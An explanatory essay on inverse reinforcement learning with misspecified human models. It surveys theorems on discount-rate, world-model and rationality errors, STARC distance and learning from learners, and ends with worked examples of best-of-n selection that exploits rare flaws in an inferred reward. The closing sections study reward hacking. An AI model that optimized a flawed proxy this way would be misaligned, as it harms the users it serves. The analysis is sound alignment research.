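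The general proof repeats this construction around every action in the dataset, with narrower windows for larger datasets. This makes the result much less alarming than it sounds, because an action can have the highest probability density and still be something the person hardly ever does. If the same learner saw 10,000 choices by the same person, about five would fall in the window. The rest would lean toward low numbers, and the learner would correctly infer a θ near 0. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and think it unlikely to occur in practice. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites the theorem as showing that arbitrarily small errors in the model can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred parameters. That is correct, but it requires the person to have a quirk at exactly the actions the learner happened to record.

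### A limit on the error

The positive theorem needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Take one action in one situation and plot the logarithm of its probability against θ. The condition requires this curve to bend downward everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c:

log π̃(a | s; θ′) ≤ log π̃(a | s; θ) + slope · (θ′ − θ) − (c/2) · ‖θ′ − θ‖²

Such a curve has only one peak, so once raising θ starts to make an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action more attractive again. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the parameter is at most (2/c) times the divergence at the true reward, averaged over the situations the person encounters.

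With unlimited data, the proof takes only a few lines. Let D(θ) be the average divergence between the person's true behavior and the model's prediction for a given θ. The quantity that the learner minimizes equals D(θ) plus a constant for the randomness in the person's own behavior, so θ̃ is the value at which D is lowest. Since the log-probabilities bend downward with curvature at least c, D bends upward with curvature at least c. Moving from the lowest point to the true parameter therefore raises D by at least a parabola's worth:

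D(θ*) ≥ D(θ̃) + (c/2) · ‖θ̃ − θ*‖²

A divergence is never negative, so dropping D(θ̃) leaves the inequality true. Rearranging gives

‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D(θ*)

and D(θ*) is the error in the model.

This derivation assumes log-concavity only for the learner's model, which designers can check without knowing how people really behave. Hong and colleagues assume it for the person's behavior as well. Their proof, which is meant to cover finite data, also contains a doubtful step. It drops a term because a KL divergence can't be negative, but the term averages over behavior under the true reward, and it would have to average over behavior under the inferred reward to be a KL divergence. The argument from unlimited data doesn't have this problem.

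Suppose c = 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01. The squared error is then at most 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, so the error is at most 0.2. These numbers could describe a yes-or-no choice where the model predicts "yes" with a probability p that follows a logistic curve in 2θ. The curvature is 4p(1 − p), which is at least 0.5 as long as p stays between 15 and 85 percent. If the model predicts 26 percent at the true θ but the person says yes 20 percent of the time, the learner shifts θ by 0.17 to match, which is slightly below the theorem's bound of 0.2.

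The gym assistant from the beginning also benefits from a better model. The table shows what happens as its designers' assumption about the person's morning discount rate approaches the true value of 0.90. The predictions and divergences are for the true benefit of 30.

| Assumed rate | Predicted visits per 100 mornings | KL divergence | Inferred benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 99.7 | 4.07 | 10.2 |
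| 0.93 | 88.4 | 1.23 | 15.6 |
| 0.91 | 38.9 | 0.08 | 24.1 |
| 0.90 | 20.5 | 0 | 30 |

If the assistant weighs sessions by the person's reflective rate of 0.95, it books the gym whenever the inferred benefit is above 13.9. Assuming 0.93 is therefore enough to bring the regret to zero, although the inferred benefit is still only about half the true benefit.

### When the limit is too loose to help

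Hong and colleagues also work out how large the divergence can get for two particular biases. One is a false belief about how the world works. Let Δ be the largest difference, for any situation and action, between the probabilities of the next situation that the person believes in and the real ones, added up over all next situations. With |A| available actions and rewards no larger than R, they show that

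D ≤ 2 · |A| · R · Δ / (1 − γ)²

The other bias is myopia, where the person discounts at γ* and the learner assumes γ̃:

D ≤ 2 · |A| · R · |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

Both limits shrink in proportion to the bias, which supports the hopeful reading. But the denominators are tiny when people care about the distant future. In the gridworlds that Hong and colleagues used for their experiments, there are five actions, the largest reward is 3 and the true discount rate is 0.98. If the person discounts at 0.97 instead, the formula limits the divergence to 500. The squared error in those gridworlds can't exceed 9 anyway, because θ lies between 1 and 4. With c = 0.5, the two discount rates would have to agree to within about 0.00003 before the guarantee ruled anything out. (The actual error may of course be much smaller than the guarantee.)

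The theorem also gives a weak limit on the error when the constant c is small. In the yes-or-no example, 4p(1 − p) approaches zero as the predicted choice becomes nearly certain, because a large change in θ then barely changes the prediction. In the top row of the gym table, with an assumed rate of 0.95 and a benefit of 30, the curvature is only 0.0004, so the theorem allows an error of more than 140 in the inferred benefit. The actual error is about 20. If some part of the reward has no effect on the predicted behavior, c is zero and the theorem sets no limit on the error. This is the case for the learner that gave the employee in the training example a five-month horizon.

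Some ordinary problems violate the condition. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which a person in the center can go up, and θ ranges from 0 to 10. Going up is the best move if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The person chooses it with a probability proportional to exp(max(θ, 10 − θ)), so going up becomes less attractive and then more attractive as θ rises. If an observer sees the person go up, either a low or a high θ could explain it. A small error in the model could change which explanation fits better, and the estimate could jump from one end of the range to the other even if no adversary chose the data.

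Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on the limit when log-concavity fails could make a catastrophically bad inference without knowing it. They expect a weaker condition would also be enough, but they haven't found one.

### Tests with simulated biases and ten people

Their experiments test whether natural biases behave more like the bad case or the good one. The first set used three gridworlds, each eight squares by four. The person can go to a distant goal, whose reward θ the learner has to infer, or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. Lava lies along the way, and 30 percent of moves go in an unintended direction. The learner assumed that the person was noisily optimal and understood all this.

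Each simulated person had one of two biases. Some underestimated the chance of a misstep, so they headed for the goal when the waypoint was closer and safer. Others discounted the future too steeply and settled for the waypoint. The researchers increased each bias gradually and calculated the exact long-run behavior, which removed sampling noise. In all three worlds, the error in the inferred reward was small when the divergence was small, and it grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

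As the person's beliefs about missteps became less accurate, the reward error rose much faster in one gridworld than in the others. The divergence also rose faster there, so it predicted the reward error better than the size of the false belief did. This supports judging a model by its predictions of behavior rather than by the error in a parameter.

The second set of experiments used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position, on a scale from 0 to 1. One group of simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines accelerate the craft, and another had stopped training early, like people who are still learning the game. The players could set engine power to any value, so the actions were continuous, as the negative theorem requires. The reward error still stayed small when the divergence was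 small.

Finally, ten people played a version of the game with simplified controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, especially if the landing pad was off-center. The researchers knew the true reward because the game set the pad's position. They trained a policy to imitate the pooled recordings and treated it as the true human behavior. The learner's model started as a near-optimal player, and the researchers mixed in more and more of the imitation policy. The inferred pad position became more accurate as the model improved, with no sign that a small remaining error could ruin the result.

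This is encouraging, but the test was easy, because mixing the true behavior into a model can only bring the model closer to it. A real improvement in the psychology of decision-making might correct one bias and introduce another, which this test couldn't cover. The experiment also pooled ten people into one average player, whose habits may differ from those of any individual.

A larger limitation is that every experiment had only one unknown number. The theorem covers longer lists of parameters, but then c depends on the combination of parameters that affects behavior least. Human values have many combinations that have little effect on behavior, and the experiments don't show how small c becomes for them. The theory also assumes that the correct model, given the same data, would recover θ* exactly. Hong and colleagues regard ambiguity about θ* as a separate problem. Skalse and Abate object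 that most real cases violate the assumption and that strong log-concavity is too opaque to rely on.

### People who are still learning

In the Lunar Lander experiment, a player who had stopped training early was one more source of misspecification. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) instead includes the learning process in the model of the person. It analyzes an observer who sees someone's choices but not the rewards they receive, and the results depend heavily on how that person learns.

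A no-regret learner is someone whose average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best option, eventually goes to zero. An observer who knows only that the person is a no-regret learner can find the best option by assuming it is whatever the person chose last. With rewards between 0 and 1, an observer who follows this rule loses at most 1 more in total than the person does while learning. If the choices take place in a sequence of different situations and the observer applies the rule separately in each one, the total extra loss is at most the number of situations.

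But the observer can't learn the rest of the person's preferences this way. A diner who orders the same dish on every visit may love it and dislike everything else, or may like all the dishes equally. Both accounts fit a no-regret learner, and watching more meals doesn't help. The paper proves that, for any method of prediction, there is a case where the total error in the estimated reward grows in proportion to the number of choices. If the restaurant stops serving the dish, an assistant that knows only the favorite has no basis for ordering anything else.

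The observer can learn much more if the person is Boltzmann-rational and their estimates of the rewards converge on the truth. Such a person never stops trying the worse options, and how often they choose each option shows how much they like it. The observer only has to count the choices, take logarithms and divide by β. With β = 1, a diner who orders three dishes 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time values the first dish 0.51 more than the second and 0.92 more than the third. If the diner's total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of meals, the observer's total error grows at about the same rate, so the observer's average error per meal goes to zero. This guarantee applies only once the diner has tried every dish, and it is weak for dishes the diner rarely orders, because the smallest choice probability is in the denominator of the error bound.

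These guarantees assume that the observer has the right model of the person and knows β. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, allow the model to be slightly wrong. They also set a more modest target. Their observer watches a friend play slot machines and tries to infer how much better the friend currently thinks one machine is than another. The friend's beliefs may be mistaken, but they drive the friend's choices, and the choices alone reveal nothing about the payoffs beyond those beliefs.

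In their reference model, the probability that the friend plays a machine is an S-shaped function of the friend's estimate of its average payoff, relative to how uncertain the friend still is. An observer who knows these probabilities exactly can invert the curve to recover the differences between the estimates. If the friend's real choice probabilities differ from the model by at most ε, the error in the recovered differences is at most ε times a constant that depends on how steep the inverted curve is. For a normal curve, a probability error of 0.001 shifts the inferred value by 0.0025 units of uncertainty when the probability is near one half, but by nearly 0.04 when it is near 1 percent. The inverted curve's steepness grows without limit as the friend settles on a favorite machine.

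Petriconi and colleagues therefore count only rounds in which the machine the friend plays and the one the friend plays most often overall each have a reasonable chance of being chosen. In simulations with four machines, they deliberately inverted the wrong curve, and the error stayed moderate. The result has the same form as the positive theorem of Hong and colleagues, and both fail when behavior is nearly certain, because such behavior carries little information about how strong a preference is. This is a problem for value learning because experts, whose choices seem the most trustworthy, tend to be the most predictable.

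### More people, same mistake

More data is not a good substitute for an accurate model. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, give an example with two actions, one better than the other. One skilled person nearly always picks the better action, and several unskilled people always pick the worse one. The learner distinguishes the two groups and gives the unskilled people a lower β. This reduces the weight of each mistake, but the mistakes still add up. With β = 1 for the skilled person and 0.1 for the others, thirteen unskilled people are enough to make the learner prefer the worse action by at least half of the full range of rewards.

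This doesn't contradict the positive theorem, because the model is far from accurate. No value of β can describe people who always pick the worse action.

Kim and colleagues found the same problem in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each simulated person knew only one shortcut. They measured how much less inferred reward the truly best behavior earned than the behavior that maximized the inferred reward, so a perfect score would be zero. The Boltzmann-type method scored 0.564 with one person and 0.550 with twenty, even though the twenty together knew every shortcut.

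Their own method assumes less about people. For each person, it takes an upper limit on how much value that person's behavior loses, and it keeps every reward function that respects all the limits. A generous limit for an unskilled person excludes almost no reward functions, so that person's mistakes can't override the evidence from others. In the same grids, the score fell from 0.389 with one person to 0.043 with twenty. However, someone has to supply the limits, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge may be unknown in practice. Even so, a true assumption can be a better basis for inference than a more precise one that is false.

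### From a close reward to good performance

Even where the positive theorem of Hong and colleagues applies, it doesn't limit how much performance can be lost, because a new environment can magnify a small error in the reward.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does offer a guarantee for new environments, but for a narrower class of errors. The person's behavior must be fully explained by a reward close to the true one, as it would be for someone slightly mistaken about the goal of a task. The learned reward then works in new environments as well as the person's own slightly mistaken one does, apart from an estimation error of the usual size. The result also covers people who are more or less random than the learner assumes. To the learner, someone twice as consistent as expected looks like someone who cares twice as much about everything. The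 inferred parameters are then far from the true ones, but the order of preferences is the same. The theory doesn't cover fully deterministic people, again because the learner can't tell from their behavior how strong their preferences are.

Short-sightedness is harder to fit into this scheme. If the learner uses the wrong discount rate, the health benefit it infers from the gym user's behavior is far from the true one and changes with the length of the delay. No single reward near the true one explains the person's behavior at every delay, so an estimate learned from one delay can be badly wrong for another.

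## A discount rate or world model that is slightly off

Hong and colleagues put a limit on the damage from a wrong discount rate, and that limit shrinks as the error shrinks. Skalse and Abate proved that a learner can't guarantee even a roughly correct reward unless its discount rate is exactly right, and they proved the same for its model of how the world works. The results are compatible because the two groups measure errors in a reward differently and allow the learner to infer different kinds of reward.

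### Rewards that come to the same thing

Skalse and Abate let a reward R(s, a, s′) depend on the current state, the action and the next state. Two such rewards can look very different and still rank all policies in the same order, for example when one is a positive multiple of the other.

Potential shaping is a less obvious change that also preserves the ranking. It gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Entering a state therefore adds γ times its number to the reward, and leaving it one step later subtracts the full number. If γ = 0.95 and a state's number is 10, the person gains 9.5 on entering and loses 10 on the next step. Someone who discounts at 0.95 values that later loss at 9.5, so the two cancel. Over a whole course of action, all that remains is the subtraction of the starting state's number, which is the same for all policies.

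S′-redistribution is any change to the reward function that preserves the average reward of every action in every state. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, adding 10 to the reward for reaching one and subtracting 10 from the reward for reaching the other doesn't change the action's average reward.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two rewards rank all policies the same way in an environment exactly when scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution can turn one into the other. Potential shaping is like a loan that must be fair at the environment's discount rate, and S′-redistribution is like a bet that must be fair at its transition probabilities. A loan that is fair at a discount rate of 0.95 is slightly unfair at 0.96.

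### From a ranking to a distance

The STARC distance removes these irrelevant differences before comparing two rewards. For each reward, it takes the version with the lowest sum of squares among all those that differ only by fair loans and bets, then divides that version by its length so that scale doesn't matter. The STARC distance is half the straight-line distance between the two results, or equivalently the sine of half the angle between them.

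Suppose a diner chooses one of three dishes every evening and values them at 10, 5 and 0, but a learner infers 10, 6 and 0. Potential shaping, which changes rewards without changing how policies compare, can only add the same number to every dish here. The smallest version of each reward therefore has an average of zero, which gives (5, 0, −5) for the true reward and (4.67, 0.67, −5.33) for the inferred one. Dividing each by its length gives (0.71, 0, −0.71) and (0.66, 0.09, −0.75), and half the distance between these is 0.057.

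This distance is useful because it limits regret. Let π₁ and π₂ be two policies, and suppose π₂ is at least as good as π₁ by the inferred reward. Then

true value lost by moving from π₁ to π₂ ≤ U · (best true value − worst true value) · STARC distance

where U is a constant that depends on the environment but not on the two rewards. For a choice among three dishes, U = 2.31 is large enough, so the diner loses at most 2.31 × 10 × 0.057, or about 1.3 an evening. The actual worst case is a loss of 1. It happens if a system replaces a mixture of 60 percent best dish and 40 percent worst dish, with a true average of 6, by the middle dish every evening.

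The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is the sum, over all transitions, of each transition's reward multiplied by how often the policy makes it, with later occasions discounted. The difference in value between two policies is therefore the difference in these frequencies multiplied by the reward, and fair loans and bets don't affect it. If π₂ is no worse than π₁ by the inferred reward, any true loss must come from the gap between the two standardized rewards, whose length is twice the STARC distance. The frequencies can differ only by a limited amount, and the size of the true reward, with loans and bets removed, is at most a fixed multiple of the difference in value between the best and worst policies.

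Skalse and Abate also prove that, for any two rewards, the loss between some pair of policies is at least the product of the range, the distance and another constant. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a low worst-case loss, and any other measure with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

The limit on harm doesn't depend on how far π₂ is from π₁. It is the same for a system that picks the better of two options and one that picks the best of a million, because both end up with a policy that is at least as good, by the inferred reward, as the one they started from. If the distance between the inferred and true rewards is small enough, no amount of optimization can turn the error into a disaster in that environment.

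How small the distance must be depends on U, which can be very large. For example, a learner might face a million options, half worth 1 and half worth 0, and get every value right except for one worthless option, which it values at 1.01. The STARC distance is only 0.001, but a system that maximizes the inferred reward picks that option and gets 0 instead of 1, the largest possible loss. In this environment U has to be about 1,000 or more, so a distance of 0.001 guarantees nothing. The cap also holds only for the dynamics and discount rate used to calculate the distance.

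### Which mistakes a Boltzmann learner can afford

Skalse and Abate call an assumed model f ε-robust to misspecification with the real model g if every reward that explains the person's behavior under f is within ε of the true reward. The definition also requires that the inferred reward would be within ε of the true one if f were correct, and that f can produce every policy that g produces. Boltzmann rationality easily meets the last condition because, if the reward is unrestricted, it can produce any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability.

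The theorem for the Boltzmann model says that it tolerates an error exactly when people act as Boltzmann-rational people with slightly different rewards would act. In symbols, g(R) = f(t(R)), where t is a change that moves no reward by more than ε. The learner then recovers t(R) in place of R. For small ε, this allows a change of up to about 2ε times the length of the standardized reward, so a tolerance of 0.05 permits a change of about 10 percent. (The 2024 conference paper gives half this figure, and the longer paper corrects it.)

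An error in β meets the condition with ε = 0, because Boltzmann probabilities depend only on the product of β and Q. A learner that assumes β = 1 for a person with β = 2 infers rewards twice as large as the true ones, which still rank every policy correctly. β is the only part of the model that the learner can get wrong if the ranking has to be exactly right.

This works only if the learner can scale all the rewards together. The designers of the gym assistant fixed the effort of a session at 5 units. If the assistant had the correct discount rate but assumed β = 2 for this person, whose β is 1, it would infer a health benefit of 35.6 instead of 30. Because it can't rescale the effort too, the error in β changes the size of the benefit relative to the effort.

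The Boltzmann model tolerates much more misspecification if the learner only has to identify the best policies and may misrank the others. People then only need to have some chance of taking every action and to choose the best action more often than any other in every situation. Almost any pattern of noise meets these conditions, but the gym user does not, because they skip four sessions in five although each is worth +5.75 on reflection.

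Other common models are more fragile. Under the maximum causal entropy model, a person trades reward against keeping their choices random. A learner that needs the exact ranking can be wrong only about the weight of that randomness. A learner that assumes perfect optimality can't tolerate any error by either standard. It uses only which actions the person takes, and rewards with the same best policy may rank the other policies in very different orders.

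### Assuming 0.95 when the rate is 0.96

In 2023, Skalse and Abate showed that a learner with the wrong discount rate isn't guaranteed to find the exact ranking of policies, or even the best policy. A year later, they proved that even nearly equal rates need not give similar rankings, as they had previously presumed they would. Their theorem covers every behavioral model whose predictions don't change when the reward is altered by loans that are fair at the model's own discount rate, which includes all three standard models. If the assumed and real rates differ at all, no such model is ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, provided only that actions sometimes affect what happens next in the environment.

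An example with three states shows why. A person in state s₀ can go to s₂ directly or make a detour through s₁. The first leg of the detour has a reward of 0.1, and every other step has a reward of zero. The person's discount factor is 0.96, and with β = 1 they take the detour 52.5 percent of the time. The learner assumes a discount factor of 0.95, so it searches for a reward that makes the detour better than the direct route by 0.1 under that assumption.

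The true reward fits, but so does the true reward plus a loan that adds 0.95x to the first leg and takes x from the second. At 0.95 the loan cancels. At 0.96 it changes the value of the detour by

0.95x − 0.96x = −0.01x

To reverse a preference worth 0.1, x must be above 10. With x = 20, the inferred reward is 19.1 for the first leg and −20 for the second. At the person's own rate of 0.96, the detour is worth 19.1 − 19.2 = −0.1, so a system that optimizes this reward takes the wrong route. If the learner had assumed 0.959 instead, x would have to be above 100. With a more accurate rate, only a larger loan can reverse the preference, but the theorem sets no limit on the size of loans.

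The threshold of 0.5 comes from rewards that consist only of a loan. Someone who discounts at 0.95 is indifferent between the two routes if the reward is a loan that is fair at 0.95, and also if the signs of that loan are reversed, so the two rewards can't be distinguished from behavior. At 0.96, however, the two rewards rank the routes in opposite orders. Their distance is therefore 1, and whatever the learner infers must be at least 0.5 from one of them. Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly orthogonal rewards, but by their formula a right angle gives 0.71. A more useful comparison is with a reward under which all policies are equally good, which is also at distance 0.5. The learner therefore isn't guaranteed to do better than an estimate that expresses no preference.

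### A correct model used at another rate

The same ambiguity can make a learner fail even when its behavioral model is correct. Suppose the gym assistant's designers know that the person discounts at 0.90 in the morning, and they want to serve the person's reflective judgment, which discounts at 0.95. They no longer know how much effort a session takes. One explanation is that a session takes an effort of 5 and brings a health benefit of 30 after twenty days. Another is that a session has no benefit and is slightly unpleasant, with a value of −1.35. At 0.90, a session is worth −1.35 under both explanations, so both predict one visit in five mornings. At 0.95, it is worth +5.75 under the first explanation and −1.35 under the second.

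The two explanations differ in that one adds 3.65 units of effort today and a return of 30 in twenty days, which cancel out at a daily discount factor of 0.90. More generally, Skalse and Abate prove that for every true reward, there is another that fits the behavior equally well and is at a distance of at least 0.5 from it once the discount rate changes. More mornings of data can't distinguish the two explanations, but knowing from another source that a session takes 5 units of effort can.

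### Slightly wrong odds

The theorem about world models uses bets instead of loans. Suppose a person knows that an action succeeds 51 percent of the time, but a learner assumes the odds are even. A bet that adds x to the reward for success and subtracts x for failure is worth nothing at even odds, so the learner can include it in the inferred reward without changing any prediction. At the real odds, the bet is worth 0.51x − 0.49x = 0.02x, so any x above 5 is enough to reverse a preference worth 0.1. If the two sets of odds differ for even one action in one state, then again no behavioral model of the usual kind is ε-robust for any ε below 0.5.

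Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a grid whose edges wrap around, where the learner and the person disagree about whether the floor is slippery. In a version of their example, a step to the right on the slippery floor goes diagonally up or down 2 percent of the time and straight otherwise. One reward gives 1 for any movement to the right. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 99 for moving diagonally right, with the signs reversed for the matching moves to the left. On the slippery floor, trying to go right earns an average of 1 under both rewards, since the second gives 0.98 × (−1) + 0.02 × 99 = 1. On a dry floor there are no diagonal moves, so going right is better under the first reward and going left is better under the second.

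A more sophisticated theory of human decision-making wouldn't necessarily help. Any model that computes the person's behavior from the values Q(s, a) is sensitive to wrong odds, because those values already average over what might happen next. Even with habits, moods and systematic biases added, its predictions would still depend on each gamble only through its average value.

### People who hardly care

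Skalse and Abate also prove a theorem about errors in the predicted behavior itself rather than in a parameter. They consider a learner whose predictions are off by at most some small amount δ for every possible reward. Such a learner is sure to infer a nearly correct reward only if rewards that are far apart always lead to policies more than δ apart. If two distant rewards lead to nearly the same policy, a person could follow the first policy when the second reward is true and the second policy when the first is true. This person would always act almost as the model predicts, but the learner would confuse the two rewards.

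No continuous behavioral model meets this condition, for any δ above zero and any distance below 1. Take someone who values tea 0.01 more than coffee. With β = 1, they choose tea 50.25 percent of the time, and they would choose it 49.75 percent of the time if they preferred coffee by the same amount. A habit of reaching for the nearer cup could shift their choices by that half a percentage point, and the learner would then infer the opposite preference. The STARC distance between the rewards for these two preferences is 1, the largest possible. Sampling error can have the same effect. After 40,000 cups, tea's expected share is still only one standard error above half.

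Skalse and Abate prove that requiring rewards to have a minimum size doesn't exclude such cases, since the size can come from parts of the reward that don't affect any choice. For example, someone who values tea at 100.01 and coffee at 100 behaves just like someone who values them at 0.01 and 0. Requiring a minimum difference between the options does help. If the person values one drink at least 1 more than the other, they choose it at least 73 percent of the time, and an error would have to move that figure by at least 23 points before the wrong drink looked better.

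The tea drinker's case is catastrophic only in relative terms. A system that always serves coffee loses the full difference between the best and worst policies, but that difference is only 0.01 per cup. The STARC distance leaves out the absolute size of the loss by design, because it divides out the size of the true reward. The learner in the three-state example also loses the full difference, which is 0.1 in that case.

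A small absolute loss may grow if the system later controls more. Suppose a resident values each additional tree in the neighborhood at 0.01, but a learner infers -0.01 after watching choices that involved one tree at a time. If the system later manages 100,000 equally valued trees and removes them all, the resident loses 1,000 units of value, even though the learner's estimate was off by only 0.02 per tree.

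### What could rule out the bad cases

These theorems are all about the worst case. A model counts as non-robust if there is a single pair of rewards that a learner might confuse, even if the learner would do well for most people. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this, and much of the longer paper's appendix is about whether extra assumptions would change the results.

The most natural objection is that the counterexamples look contrived, since hardly anyone values the first leg of a detour at 19.1 and the second at −20, or cares 99 times as much about a diagonal slip as about a straight step. This objection is strong for one-step loans and small gaps in the odds, but weaker for long delays, because the gap between two discount rates compounds. Over twenty days, a loan that is fair at 0.95 gives 0.358x today for a repayment of x. At 0.96, the repayment is worth 0.442x today, so the loan is worth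 −0.084x, and any x above 1.2 reverses a preference worth 0.1. Exercise, study and saving all involve such offsetting rewards.

Designers can also restrict the rewards that the learner considers. If rewards may depend only on the state and the action, and not on what happens next, nobody can add a bet to a reward without changing its average. If only a single transition has any reward, no two candidates differ by a loan. In both cases the proofs no longer apply. But the second restriction works by making discounting mostly irrelevant. With one rewarding transition and no element of chance, the best plan at any discount rate is to reach that transition as soon as possible. A restriction is also useful only if the person's true reward satisfies it, and the learner may still fail even where the proofs don't apply. If the exact ranking matters, the Boltzmann model tolerates wrong odds on a restricted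 set only when, for every reward in the set, they change behavior exactly as a different β would.

Assuming that a person's true reward is plausible is not enough, because implausible rewards also fit the same behavior and the learner might choose one of them. Skalse and Abate show that adding a matching assumption about the learner can work. If the true reward belongs to some set with a probability of 99 percent, the learner picks from that set whenever it can, and the model is robust within the set, then the inferred reward is close to the true one with a probability of at least 99 percent. The set might contain all sufficiently simple rewards, or all those that are zero almost everywhere. Nobody has shown that human values belong to a set for which this works.

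A wrong discount rate can even be harmless, under narrow conditions, if the learner picks a particular reward from among those that fit the behavior. From the frequencies of a person's choices, a Boltzmann learner can work out how much worse each action is than the best one in the same situation. It can then treat this shortfall as a negative immediate reward, and as the only reward. The best action always earns 0, so the best possible future reward is also 0 at any discount rate, and the reward explains the behavior at all of them. It also ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, provided that the environment stays the same and one judges the policies at the person's own discount rate.

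Skalse and Abate argue that a learner's preferences among the rewards that fit can't matter much. But their definition also tests the learner on people who match its model, and it may judge the result at a discount rate those people don't use. No choice among the rewards that fit can pass that test. The shortfall method fails in the same situation because it treats short-sightedness as a value. It would give the gym user a reward of −1.35 for each session and never book one. A learner using this method can reproduce a person's judgment in familiar conditions, but it can't correct that judgment or carry it over to a new environment.

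Skalse and Abate conclude that people should use inverse reinforcement learning cautiously. They recommend examining learned rewards before relying on them, adding other sources of data, and using optimizers that account for possible errors in the reward.

### Why the same mistake has a linear bound elsewhere

Hong and colleagues avoid the negative result by restricting the reward to a fixed list of parameters and assuming strong log-concavity, which means that every change in those parameters affects the predicted behavior.

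In the three-state example, suppose the learner knows that the direct route is worth 4 and the first leg of the detour is worth nothing, so only the reward for the second leg is unknown. Its true value is 5. At the true discount rate of 0.96, the detour is worth 4.8, which is 0.8 more than the direct route. A learner that assumes a rate of 0.95 infers a reward of 4.8/0.95, or about 5.05, for the second leg to account for this difference. The error is about 1 percent, and it would shrink as the assumed rate got closer to the true one.

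If the rewards for both legs are unknown, the learner's predictions depend only on the first reward plus 0.95 times the second. Adding a loan changes both rewards without changing any prediction, so the log-probability is flat in that direction and the constant c in Hong and colleagues' theorem is zero. Their condition excludes exactly the loans and bets on which the negative theorems depend. They set aside the ambiguity of rewards as a separate problem, but a wrong discount rate does the most damage through that ambiguity.

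The choice of distance measure also matters. The table compares four mistakes by the squared parameter error that Hong and colleagues use, by the STARC distance at the person's own discount rate, and by the true value that an agent that fully optimizes the inferred reward would lose per choice.

| Mistake | True and inferred parameters | Squared error | STARC distance | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
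| β assumed to be 1 instead of 2 | 5 and 10 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Rate of 0.95 instead of 0.96, one unknown reward | 5 and 5.05 | 0.003 | 0 | 0 |
| Rate of 0.95 instead of 0.96, two unknown rewards and a loan of 20 | (0.1, 0) and (19.1, −20) | 761 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Tea drinker taken for a coffee drinker | 0.01 and −0.01 | 0.0004 | 1 | 0.01 |

The squared error is large for the harmless mistake about β and tiny for the reversed preference. The STARC distance gets the direction right in every row but doesn't distinguish a loss of 0.01 from a loss of 1,000.

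Measured in absolute terms, the damage from loans does shrink with the error in the discount rate, as long as rewards are bounded. If the loans never change the reward of a transition by more than R, the most they can distort the comparison between two policies is

2R · |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where γ̃ is the rate at which the loans are fair and γ* the rate at which one judges the policies. The limit that Hong and colleagues derive for myopia has the same form, with the number of actions as an extra factor. For rates of 0.95 and 0.96, it comes to 10R. That is still ten times the largest change to any single reward, so a gap of 0.01 is small only for someone who doesn't look far ahead.

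Designers can check which of the two results describes their system by looking for ways to change the reward parameters that leave all the predicted choices the same or nearly the same. A learner with one unknown number may have none, but a reward model with millions of parameters almost certainly has many, and its training procedure then determines which of the rewards that fit it learns.

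## Picking the best of n options when one in a thousand exploits a bias

Even a reward that is right for almost every option can do harm if a system searches hard enough for the highest score. In this constructed example, the gym assistant also chooses purchases for its user. It draws n offers at random, scores each with the inferred reward and accepts the one with the highest score. Most offers have no delayed effects, so the assistant scores them correctly despite its wrong discount rate. Their true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

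One offer in a thousand is a trap that gives the user 8.16 units of enjoyment immediately and takes away 50.65 units twenty days later, like an expensive loan. At the reflective discount rate of 0.95, it is worth −10, but in the moment the user discounts at 0.90 and wants it as much as something worth 2. The assistant assumes a rate of 0.95, so it infers a later loss of only about 17 and gives the offer a score of 2, higher than any ordinary offer can score. It overrates each trap by 12, so its average error over all offers is 0.012.

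The highest of n numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 averages n/(n + 1), and the probability that n offers include no trap is 0.999ⁿ. The average true value of the accepted offer is therefore

0.999ⁿ · n/(n + 1) − 10 · (1 − 0.999ⁿ)

| Offers searched | Chance of accepting a trap | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 9 | 0.9% | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.09 | −0.06 |
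| 1,000 | 63% | 1.63 | −5.96 |

As the number of offers grows, the score keeps rising, but the average true value peaks at nine offers. From 46 offers on, the user would be better off with an offer picked at random, and with further search the average true value approaches −10.

A spot check of 100 random offers will probably miss the problem, because nine times in ten it will contain no trap and the scores will match the true values perfectly. If traps are rarer, the average true value still falls sharply, but only in larger searches. When one offer in a million is a trap, the average true value peaks at 0.99 with a search of about 300 offers, but with a million offers it is again about −6.

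Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n selection from a language model can perform optimally with an ideal choice of n, if the starting model is likely enough to produce good answers. They also proved that when n is large, the method suffers from reward hacking, meaning it selects answers that score well without being good.

### Wrong on average or wrong everywhere

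Best-of-n selection can only pick an option that is among the n draws. The chance that a particular option is among them is at most n times its chance in a single draw, so the procedure makes no option more than n times as likely as before. If the scores are off by c on average, then

expected overestimate of the chosen option ≤ n · c

In the example, this limit is 1.2 for 100 offers, and the actual overestimate is 1.14. For 1,000 offers, the limit is 12 and the overestimate is 7.6. The limit becomes looser as the draws start to include more than one trap, because the assistant can accept only one. Demski and Garrabrant give a corresponding limit for quantilization, with 1/f in place of n.

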